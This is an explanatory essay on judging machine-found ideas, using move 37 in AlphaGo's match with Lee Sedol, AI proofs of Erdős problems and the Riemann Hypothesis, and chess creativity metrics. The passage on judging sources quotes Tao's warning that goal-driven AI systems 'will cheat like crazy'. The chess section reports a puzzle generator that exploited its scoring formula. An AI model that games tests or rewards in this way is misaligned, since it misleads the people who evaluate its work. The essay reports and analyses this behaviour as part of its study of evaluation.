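# Machine reasoning that people would not have conceived: how to recognise it and judge its quality

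## What does it mean for reasoning to lie beyond human imagination?

Since about 2016, computer programs have produced board game moves, designs and mathematical proofs that no person had proposed, and that some experts at first took for mistakes. The best-known case from games is move 37, which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The best-known case from mathematics is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked it out with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. Software confirmed the proof within a day, but no human yet fully understands it, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

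In such cases, it is hard for people to tell good reasoning from bad, because they could not have produced it themselves and perhaps cannot follow it. A patient has a mild version of this problem with a surgeon, but can ask a second surgeon. When a machine produces a new result, there may be no one else who follows the argument any better.

### Finding, checking and understanding

It helps to separate three abilities. Finding is producing a solution. Checking is establishing that it is correct or good. Understanding is knowing why it works, well enough to explain and reuse it.

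In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls a high-school contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051, or write it as a product of smaller whole numbers, without a calculator. The slow way is to try dividing by each prime in turn, up to the square root of 8,051, which is about 90. The first prime that works is 83, the twenty-third on the list, so this method takes twenty-two failed divisions before it succeeds. Pomerance suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem.

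Confirming the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051. The factor 83 is a simple example of a certificate, which is evidence that lets anyone confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find.

Pomerance didn't notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, or 83 and 97. Anyone can check this answer by multiplying 83 by 97, but they learn nothing from that about how to factor the next number. Someone who understands the trick can factor 2,021 almost at sight (45² − 2², so 43 × 47). They also know when to give up on it, because it is quick only for the few numbers that have a divisor close to their square root.

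With larger numbers, finding a factor becomes enormously harder than checking one. A *Scientific American* column once estimated that a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. By 1994 Pomerance's own method, the quadratic sieve, had factored it, and checking the answer still took a single multiplication. The check is the same whether the factor came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a program that nobody trusts, since, as Pomerance puts it, "the integers have the last and definitive word". No one knows whether every problem with easily checked answers also has a quick way of finding them, a famous question that computer scientists call P versus NP.

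Checking an answer can be harder than finding it. A Go player can find a move in seconds that nobody alive could prove to be the best on the board. In mathematics, until recently, the only way to check a proof was to follow it, but people can now check a proof without understanding it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote after Alpöge's announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

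### How machines come to find unfamiliar things

A neural network is a long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it examples, compare its output with the output they wanted, and use an automatic procedure to adjust each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula performs the task, often on inputs it wasn't trained on. Nobody wrote the rules it follows, and an engineer can print every number and still be unable to say why the network rated one move above another.

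Search is an older technique, in which a game program lists its available moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on, then picks the move that leads to the best positions. The list grows fast. A Go player often has 200 or more legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.6 billion lines of play. AlphaGo kept the search manageable with two kinds of neural network: a policy network, which estimates which moves are likely, and a value network, which estimates who is winning.

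In self-play, a program generates its own examples by playing against itself, and training makes the winning side's choices more probable. Training doesn't reward moves for looking sensible to a human player, so the program can drift far from human habits as long as it keeps winning.

DeepMind later applied the approach to mathematics with a system called AlphaProof. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), AlphaProof trained on about 80 million mathematical statements by the same kind of trial and reward as DeepMind's game program AlphaZero. The statements were in Lean, a language for formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step against fixed rules of logic. AlphaProof is rewarded for a proof that passes this check, as AlphaZero was for winning a game.

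A large language model, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It writes an argument one fragment at a time, and the writing is fluent whether or not the argument is sound. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" AI model with the proof checker, an older, hyper-literal style of program that accepts or rejects Lean proofs.

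Several of the successes in mathematics come from combining an unreliable generator with a reliable test. In AlphaEvolve, another system that Dong-A Ilbo describes, a language model writes many candidate solutions as computer code, only the top tenth go on to the next round, and the cycle repeats tens of thousands of times. A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried it on 67 problems. On most of them it rediscovered the best known solution, and on some it found a better one. Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut told the newspaper that even if eight ideas in ten are wrong, the other two can start new research, because solutions written as code are easy to verify. The process depends on candidates being easy to check, but nobody has to understand why the winning one works.

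### Three strengths of "no human would have thought of it"

In its weakest sense, "beyond human imagination" can mean that nobody had proposed the idea before. Checking this requires a search of earlier work, which is easy to get wrong. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes a November 2025 OpenAI paper that credited GPT-5 with solving ten of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It soon emerged that the model had found existing solutions online that had gone unnoticed.

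Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124, open for more than 30 years, in about six hours. This time the proof may well have been new. But Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, and without that condition the statement follows from a known result. The proof was missing from the literature because specialists had overlooked the omission for years and hadn't noticed that there was an easy problem to solve. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence that people could not have conceived it.

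A stronger claim is that nobody was likely to propose the idea without the machine. Records of past work cannot show what would have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect: how many capable people tried, for how long, and what they tried instead. Move 37 is unusual because AlphaGo's policy network gave it a prior probability, an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play it.

Independent discovery by people is evidence that a result was not beyond human imagination. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. If that draft is correct, people were able to prove the theorem without AI, though it may still be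 that no person would have taken Claude's route to it.

The strongest claim is that nobody could grasp the idea even when shown it. That people do not understand a result yet is poor evidence for this, since a first proof is often much longer than it needs to be. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had got the argument down to half a page. Better evidence would be the failure of serious and repeated attempts to teach the idea, or else a general argument about the limits of human minds, such as the one from natural selection that Wolpert (2022) makes in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*

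### Meno's paradox

The worry that people cannot recognise what they do not already know is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*. After he and Socrates fail to define virtue, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know its nature, and what he will choose as the object of his search. Meno then asks, if Socrates does hit upon the answer, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924).

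Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People cannot inquire into what they know, because they already have it, or into what they do not know, because they have no idea what to inquire into. He addresses how a search can begin but leaves out how it can end, which is the question that matters for judging machines. *Meno’s Paradox*, a teaching page from Fordham University, restores the problem of recognising the answer with an example. A person with no idea what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether the word means a figure with 1,000 angles or one with 1,001.

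Plato has Socrates answer that learning is recollection. The standard modern reply does not rely on that theory, and it came out of a dispute with the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, quotes Polanyi's version of the paradox, in which searching for a solution seems absurd because a person who knows what to look for has no problem left to solve, and a person who does not know has no hope of finding it. Polanyi concluded that scientists must rely on tacit knowledge, which they have but cannot put into words. Bradie answered that the paradox can be resolved without tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed and rejected the premise that there is no problem if you know what you are looking for.

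Factoring shows why that premise is false. "Two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051" fully describes what the solver is looking for. Pomerance had that description for the whole five minutes and still didn't find the answer. A person can know what test an answer must pass, and be able to apply it to any candidate, without knowing which candidate will pass. They can therefore check candidates from any source, including a machine whose workings they don't understand.

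So the reply works wherever the judge has a suitable description and can apply it. Sometimes no such description exists. Meno and Socrates lacked one for virtue, and people lack one when they ask whether a policy is wise or a theorem important. A Live Science opinion piece, *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, observes that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, nearly all of them dead ends, and that picking out the consequential ones takes mathematical judgment. Nobody has written that judgment down as a test. Polanyi's point still holds here, since he asked how scientists recognise a good problem in the first place. The description can also be wrong, as with the missing condition in Erdős problem 124.

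The other failure occurs when a description exists but the judge cannot apply it. A winning move in Go is defined exactly as one after which the player can force a win against every possible reply, but no person or computer can run through all the replies from the middle of a game. A long formal proof is easier to judge, because a person who could never read 17 million lines can have a program check them. The judge then has to trust the program and confirm that the statement it checked is the one people meant.

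### What a judge can go on

Direct checks, such as multiplying out a factorisation, confirming a counterexample or running a proof through a checker, are the best evidence where they are available. Their advantage is that they don't require trusting the source's honesty or competence.

Test results come next, such as games won, a design's measured performance or a drug's effect in a trial. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. They do have experiments, which are slower and leave more room for error but don't require anyone to understand the proposal. The danger with tests is the exploit, a solution that scores well but fails at what the test was meant to measure. Tao warned in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve" it.

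When people cannot test an answer, they can look at how often its source was right on earlier questions that were later settled independently. That record is informative only to the extent that the new case resembles the earlier ones, and an unfamiliar idea may resemble them very little.

A judge can also ask for an explanation. Among people, clear explanation used to be a fair sign of competence, because bad mathematicians tended to write badly. Tao told Live Science that AI "has broken that signal". An explanation may also describe something other than the result it accompanies. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the Lean proof released with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve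 the problem, but a reader of the paper would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

Finally, a judge can have rival sources challenge each other. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, in the hope that the judge can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, even without being able to find it alone. If one side claims that 8,051 is prime, the other can reply that it is divisible by 83, and a judge who would not have found that factor can check the division. Few disputes can be settled by a single fact that the judge can verify, however, and two systems with similar training may share a mistake, in which case neither will point it out.

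## What happened at move 37, and was the move good?

A Go move has no certificate like the one that confirmed the factors of 8,051. People had to judge move 37 by other means, and many changed their minds about it within hours.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays on the board unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Players count lines from the nearest edge because a stone's distance from the edge largely determines what it is useful for. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* quotes an old saying that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat. Influence means the effect of stones on the empty area around them, which may later become territory.

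### Game two, 10 March 2016

AlphaGo had won the first game in Seoul the day before, and in the second it played Black, which moves first. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post from the day of the game by a developer of Go software, describes two unusual moves in the opening. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, when professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it played a peep, which threatens to cut two of the opponent's stones apart. Players usually save that move for much later, and never play it without making the extension first.

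Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. The target is usually a stone on the third line. The defender then pushes along that line and takes some territory underneath, while the attacker gets a row of stones on the fourth line, facing the centre. Players regard this as a fair exchange. AlphaGo targeted a stone on the fourth line and played its own on the fifth, so the defender could take a strip of territory one line deeper than usual. Go players were taught that this was too much territory to give up for influence that might prove useless.

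On the English broadcast, the professional Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Google Arts & Culture says one match commentator checked his screens for a mistake before saying that he thought this was "an original move". In the players' forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one poster passed on a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but this is hearsay and may refer to a different move.

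Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply, about an eighth of the two hours on his clock. The game lasted almost five hours, and he resigned when he was a few points behind. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), he said at the press conference that he was speechless, that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game".

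By then opinion of the shoulder hit had already turned. Kierulf called it creative that same day, and said it made the odd peep at move 15 work and helped Black take ten points of territory in that area. Two days after the game, Quartz's *It's not a human move* described it as pivotal and said some people had taken it for a glitch. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, later said that it "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced player would have chosen it. Even Gu Li came round to studying the program closely. Six months after the match, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) reported that Gu had worked through all five games for DeepMind with Fan and another professional, Zhou Ruiyang.

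People laughed at the move before AlphaGo won the game and praised it afterwards. Some of those who changed their minds had surely also worked through the position. But nobody had proved anything about the move, and the early praise came too soon after the game to rest on long analysis.

### How AlphaGo came to choose a 1-in-10,000 move

Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". The number measures how human a move looks, not how good it is, so the program did not go against its own advice by playing move 37.

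*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan. Its policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games on an internet Go server. Training raised the probability it gave to the move the human had played in each position. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. The search used the network's probabilities as priors.

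The value network learned from the results of games between machines. The team took a copy of the policy network and trained it further by self-play, rewarding it for wins, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. They then had this stronger player produce 30 million positions, each from a separate game against itself, and trained the value network to predict who had won. Because AlphaGo's priors came from human habits, a move could have a low prior even if the value network rated the resulting position highly.

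During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations. Each one started from the current position and followed a line of play, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the prior. Total visits counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The second term is a bonus for plausible-looking moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

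When a simulation reached a position that was new to the search, AlphaGo estimated its value with the value network and also played the game out to the end with a crude, very fast network. It averaged the two results and used the average to update Q for every move along the line. Silver and colleagues found that the version using both methods won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

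A toy example shows what a prior of 1 in 10,000 does here. The numbers are invented, not AlphaGo's figures for move 37. Suppose a position has two moves worth considering. One is the obvious choice, with a prior of 0.5. The search has visited it 100,000 times and rates it at Q = 0.15, a 57.5% chance of winning. The other is a strange move with a prior of 0.0001, which the search has never tried. Assume that an untried move counts as an even game, with Q = 0, and that c is 5.

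| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.0079 | 0.1579 |
| Strange | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.1581 | 0.1581 |

The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so the strange move's bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 316, or about 0.16. That is just enough to put it ahead, so the next simulation tries it, after nearly 100,000 visits to other moves. With a prior of 1 in 100, it would first have been tried after fewer than 80 visits.

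Whether the search returns to the strange move depends almost entirely on what it finds there. Suppose the first evaluation is 0.30, a 65% chance of winning. The bonus halves to 0.08, but the sum is now 0.38, far above the obvious move's 0.158, so the search tries the strange move again. If later evaluations stay near 0.30, the search keeps visiting the move even after its bonus has shrunk to almost nothing. After about another 100,000 simulations, the strange move has more visits than the obvious one, and the program plays it. If the first evaluation had been −0.10 instead, the sum would have dropped below zero, and the search would not have returned to the move until the total reached about a million.

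The prior controls how soon and how often the search considers a move, and the value estimates determine whether the move remains a candidate. A low prior delays a good move but doesn't rule it out if the search runs long enough.

AlphaGo played better with the human-trained network doing this job than with a stronger network trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people spread their choices over a range of promising moves, which gives the search more candidates to test, while the network trained to win concentrates on a single best move. The version that played Lee was newer than the one in the paper, but Google's 1-in-10,000 figure suggests that it also contained a network for estimating what people would play.

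### Was it a good move?

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Google Arts & Culture that a move counts as creative only if it is effective as well as original, because anyone can play an original move by playing at random. This is a sensible standard, but it is hard to show that one move among many was effective.

Strictly, a move is sound if it does not turn a won position into a lost one. Nobody can check every possible continuation from the middle of a game, so every judgment of move 37 is an estimate.

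The result of the game is the weakest evidence that the move was good, though it was probably what persuaded most people. AlphaGo won, but the result also depended on its other moves and on Lee's. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This shows that the stone turned out to be useful, but not that another move would have done worse, since a strong player will generally find a use for whatever stones are already on the board.

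AlphaGo's own estimates are slightly better evidence. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that the program gave itself a high chance of winning from about the middle of the game, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. It did win that game. But the estimates came from the same networks and search that had picked the move, so they are not an independent check on it.

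One way people can check unfamiliar play for themselves is tewari, in which a player imagines removing stones of both colours that roughly cancel out, to see whether what remains makes sense by ordinary standards. In *Challenge Match*, his commentary on game five, Fan describes how the veteran professional Nie Weiping used tewari on that game's opening. Nie removed four stones of each colour, and the remaining black stones were plainly crowded and inefficient. He concluded that AlphaGo had been right to prefer White. Fan points out that the removed stones did not balance exactly, so the method gives an approximate answer. Tewari is also better suited to a finished local exchange than to a move like 37, whose value depends on how the whole board develops over the next 50 or 100 moves.

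The best evidence comes from later and stronger programs, above all KataGo, a free program that learned largely by self-play. Lantz reports in *go lives* that when Shin Jinseo, the top human player, played a match against KataGo, he started with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move, and lost the first game before winning the next two. People have found ways to beat programs of this class by steering them into positions they misjudge, but nothing suggests that move 37 led to such a position.

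AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a published KataGo analysis, supports the move. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. In online discussions, players who have run the game through KataGo report that it rates move 37 as very good but not quite the best, that the estimated chance of winning hardly changes when AlphaGo plays it, and that Lee's reply was KataGo's first choice. These reports are informal, and the results depend on the version of the program and how long it ran, but anyone with a computer can repeat the test.

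A good move usually leaves an engine's estimate of the chance of winning about where it was, because the estimate is already based on both sides playing well. Large changes mostly come from mistakes, or from moves that the engine had overlooked. That move 37 "hardly changed the chance of winning" is therefore consistent with its being sound, but does count against calling it decisive. If Lee then found the best reply, he lost nothing in the exchange, and AlphaGo's advantage must have come from somewhere else in the game.

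Observers at the time disagreed about where Lee lost the game. According to the forum thread, the professional Myungwan Kim said around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a fight at the top of the board. The British Go Association thought that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in the centre.

KataGo's main developer reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior probability of about 25% before any search, which makes the shoulder hit one of its leading candidates. AlphaGo's figure was 0.01%. The gap is so large because AlphaGo's network had learned to predict human moves, while KataGo's learned from the play of a strong program. The developer also doubts that finding the move required brute calculation, since the sequences that follow are fairly simple and a professional could have read them out. Professionals in 2016 instead lacked the judgement that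 the resulting positions were good for Black.

KataGo learned by methods that descend from AlphaGo's, so its evaluation is not fully independent, and both programs could overvalue influence. But KataGo is much stronger and trained on its own games, and there is no particular sign of a shared error. On the present evidence, move 37 was a very good move, though other moves in the position were about as good.

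The engines' evaluations also leave out the move's effect on Lee's clock. The time he spent on his reply left him less for later, and by the end he was in his last period of overtime while AlphaGo was in its first. Surprise may have helped AlphaGo a little, but it would have helped just as much if the move had been slightly bad.

### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in game four, Lee was losing again. He had been taking secure territory while AlphaGo built up a large area of influence, which he had to break into. At move 78 he played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, in the middle of that area. AlphaGo replied badly, its position collapsed, and Lee won his only game of the match.

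Nobody laughed this time, and people soon named the move the "Touch of God". In August the London Review of Books (2016) wrote that it had probably become the most talked-about move in the history of Go. Players could recognise what kind of move it was. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), one called it an ordinary, basic type of tactic and wondered how AlphaGo could have missed it. Another replied that the surrounding stones made it far from ordinary, and that Redmond had not seen it coming either.

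The move received more praise than the analysis supported. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, describes talking with Redmond the day after the game. Redmond had gone through the position carefully, some of it with the DeepMind team, and was convinced that the move did not work because Black had an answer that AlphaGo had failed to find.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. A poster in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, relaying an interview with Hassabis, said that few of AlphaGo's simulations had probably included the wedge before Lee played it. The search divides its simulations among many lines of play, so positions further down a line get fewer than the current one. In the toy example of the search rule, an untried move with the same prior gets a bonus of 0.16 after 100,000 visits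 but only 0.05 after 10,000. AlphaGo could find a strange move of its own late in the search and still play it, but by the time Lee played one, the program had already chosen moves that led to a position where it mattered.

If Redmond is right, move 78 fails against a perfect opponent, but AlphaGo was not one. If Lee's position was already lost, no move would have worked against perfect play, and it was sensible to play the move that AlphaGo was most likely to answer wrongly. In practice, move 78 worked very well. Experts who admired it on the day were right that it was a good move to play but, on Redmond's analysis, wrong if they thought it refuted AlphaGo's position.

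Experts first took the shoulder hit for a mistake and immediately praised the wedge, although the shoulder hit was sounder and the wedge has a refutation. The wedge led to a visible collapse within a few moves, and players already knew that type of move. The shoulder hit's benefits came more slowly, and players had learned to avoid moves of that form. Neither difference is much evidence of which move was better. Experts don't always object to unfamiliar moves. In game five, AlphaGo played a jump at move 40 that, in Fan's words, "surpassed our imagination", yet everyone agreed that it was right as soon as they saw it.

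### Which odd moves people remember

AlphaGo's move 37 has since become more famous than Lee's move 78. In his tenth-anniversary essay, Hassabis refers to move 37 five times, once as the name for a kind of breakthrough, and never mentions move 78. That is natural in an essay about what AlphaGo led to, but this shift means that most people now know the strange machine move from a story in which the experts doubted it and the machine was right.

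During a complicated fight on the left side in game five, AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for Lee's move 59, and a group of its own stones died. Live commentators had already found a way for it to do much better. Fan wondered whether this was another critical blunder, but the program's data showed that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, partly because the dead stones had made a different attack possible. Even so, Fan judged the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and he thought AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game immediately.

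This exchange looked like a mistake to experts, just as move 37 had, and AlphaGo won both games. This time the experts seem to have been right, but AlphaGo was far enough ahead to win anyway. So if a reader knows only that a machine made a baffling move and went on to win, they can't tell whether the move was good. If Lee had won game two, commentators would have had little reason to return to move 37, except perhaps to explain where AlphaGo went wrong.

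## How can one tell that people would not have found an idea?

KataGo's analysis supports the claim that move 37 was good. Whether a professional would ever have played it is a separate question that needs its own evidence, because an idea can be good or new without being both.

### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody had it before. A pupil who works out unaided that 8,051 is 90² − 7² is creative only in the psychological sense, because mathematicians have known the trick since antiquity. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, points out that an idea may also be new only to an AI system. If a program learned purely by playing itself, every good idea it uses is new in this sense.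 If a language model was trained on much of the published literature, it is hard to tell whether it worked an idea out or encountered it in training.

Boden also described three ways new ideas arise. People can combine familiar ideas that nobody had put together. They can explore a space of ideas, which is everything an accepted set of rules or a style allows. Or they can transform the space by changing one of its rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. The resulting ideas are impossible under the old rules, so transformation comes closest to what people mean by "beyond human imagination". But people made that change in geometry themselves, so a transformed space does not prove that changing it required a machine.

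The labels also depend on which rules one counts. Move 37 was legal, so AlphaGo found it by exploring the space that the rules of Go define, but the move broke a rule that professionals had learned about the fifth line.

### Searching for earlier work

The obvious test of historical novelty is to look for earlier publications. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website collecting the problems Erdős left scattered across papers and letters. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked as open.

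That month Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing solutions online, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (November 2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the two mathematicians who had done the work, list the ten as published solutions that they had located, not as new proofs.

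Others soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. AI was also credited with solving Problem 397, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), that problem was a question on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

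*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts results on Erdős problems that AI systems reached without significant human help. Nobody has identified comparable earlier work for 57 of them, and for another 24 somebody identified it afterwards. So of 81 results with no known precedent at the time, about 30% turned out to have one. This is a rough estimate, and the true share could be higher because more old papers may surface, although "comparable" work need not be identical.

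If a search finds an earlier solution, the idea is not historically new. If it finds nothing, some doubt remains, especially where the literature is badly indexed. Even people who compile lists of open problems for a living miss earlier solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection meant for testing AI, had to drop a question in group theory because its answer was already in print. Language models are improving these searches. When a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 of Bloom's "open" conjectures, it addressed 13, mostly by finding old solutions that people had forgotten.

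A result may be really new only because hardly anyone had tried to find it. Nobody could find a precedent for Barreto and Price's next success, the solution to Problem 728, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes the problem as a minor one that was solved with known methods.

### Measuring surprise in games

Games allow a more direct estimate of what people would do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the moves of chess players at different levels of skill. Maia learned from games on the site Lichess and uses no search, so its predictions are closer to a player's first instinct than to long calculation. A researcher could call a move surprising if Maia gives it a very low probability, much as Google did with AlphaGo's 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37.

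*Maia-2* (2024) reports that the original Maia networks are volatile across skill levels. They may predict that players at one level will handle a position correctly, that slightly better players will blunder, and that still better players will get it right. A more basic problem is that such a model estimates what people play, not what they think of. If a Go professional considers a shoulder hit on the fifth line and rejects it, the game record won't show that they thought of it.

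A move that any one player is very unlikely to choose may still be likely to occur to someone in a large community. Suppose that each strong player has a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing some move. If 10,000 of them meet the position independently, the chance that at least one plays it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The real chance is probably lower, because players who learned from the same books tend to overlook the same things. Even so, the claim that a given expert would almost certainly not play a move is much weaker than the claim that nobody ever would.

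Feng and colleagues measured surprise without a model of human play. They had the chess engine Stockfish search each position to increasing depth, on the assumption that a shallow search resembles intuition and a deep one gives something closer to the truth. The more depth the engine needs to find the best move, the more counter-intuitive the move. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a follow-up by other means, gives their score as

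0.8 · d/50 − 0.1 · v/9

Here d is the depth, up to 50, at which Stockfish first finds the move, and v is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position counts as counter-intuitive if its score exceeds 0.1. This requires a depth of at least 7 if the move captures nothing and at least 13 if it takes a queen. The required depth is presumably greater for captures because players look at them first.

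The team chose these weights for how well they ranked 39 positions that people found counter-intuitive above 45 that people did not, so the formula rests on a fairly small sample of human judgements. When the team rewarded a puzzle generator for high scores, the generator exploited the formula by producing boards with too many pieces, and positions in which the defender could give pointless checks that complicated the engine's search. Eight strong players later rated the counter-intuitiveness of puzzles that had all passed the test, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their ratings averaged 1.70 for puzzles from Lichess and 2.12 for those in a booklet that experienced players had helped to select.

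A counter-intuitive move can be old, since an engine may need a deep search to find even a famous sacrifice from the nineteenth century. The team therefore measured novelty separately, roughly as the number of pieces that must change to turn a position into its nearest match in the Lichess collection. This measure detects copied positions but not copied ideas, because the same sacrifice can work on two very different boards.

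### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The way a machine learned is not enough to show that its ideas are foreign to people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human ideas inside AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without seeing any human games.

The team started from concepts that ordinary chess programs compute by explicit formulas. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a side has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion), to broader ones, such as king safety and mobility (the freedom of the pieces to move). For each concept, the team fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, and tested how well it predicted the concept's value. They did this at every stage of the network's processing and at many points in its training. Many concepts were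 easier to predict from the inside of the network than from the raw board, which suggests that the network was computing something closely related to them. Early in training, the network's evaluations depended mostly on material, the count of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

So a system trained without human games need not develop ideas foreign to people, perhaps because the same distinctions are useful to any chess player. But a probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and the reconstructions were incomplete. What they missed could be noise or ideas for which people have no name. The probes also show only correlation, so they don't establish that AlphaZero uses the concepts when it picks a move. Still, the result means that a claim of novelty needs evidence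 about the particular idea, beyond the absence of human games from the training.

### The unit distance problem

The best-documented case of a surprising machine idea in mathematics concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since almost every point has four neighbours one unit away and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

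Erdős found more pairs of points at unit distance in the same grid by choosing a different distance as the unit. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at distance √65, for example one step across and eight up, or four left and seven down. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs at unit distance. Numbers with more such representations give even more pairs, but they are larger and need larger grids. The total grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, and the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above some fixed number greater than 1, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

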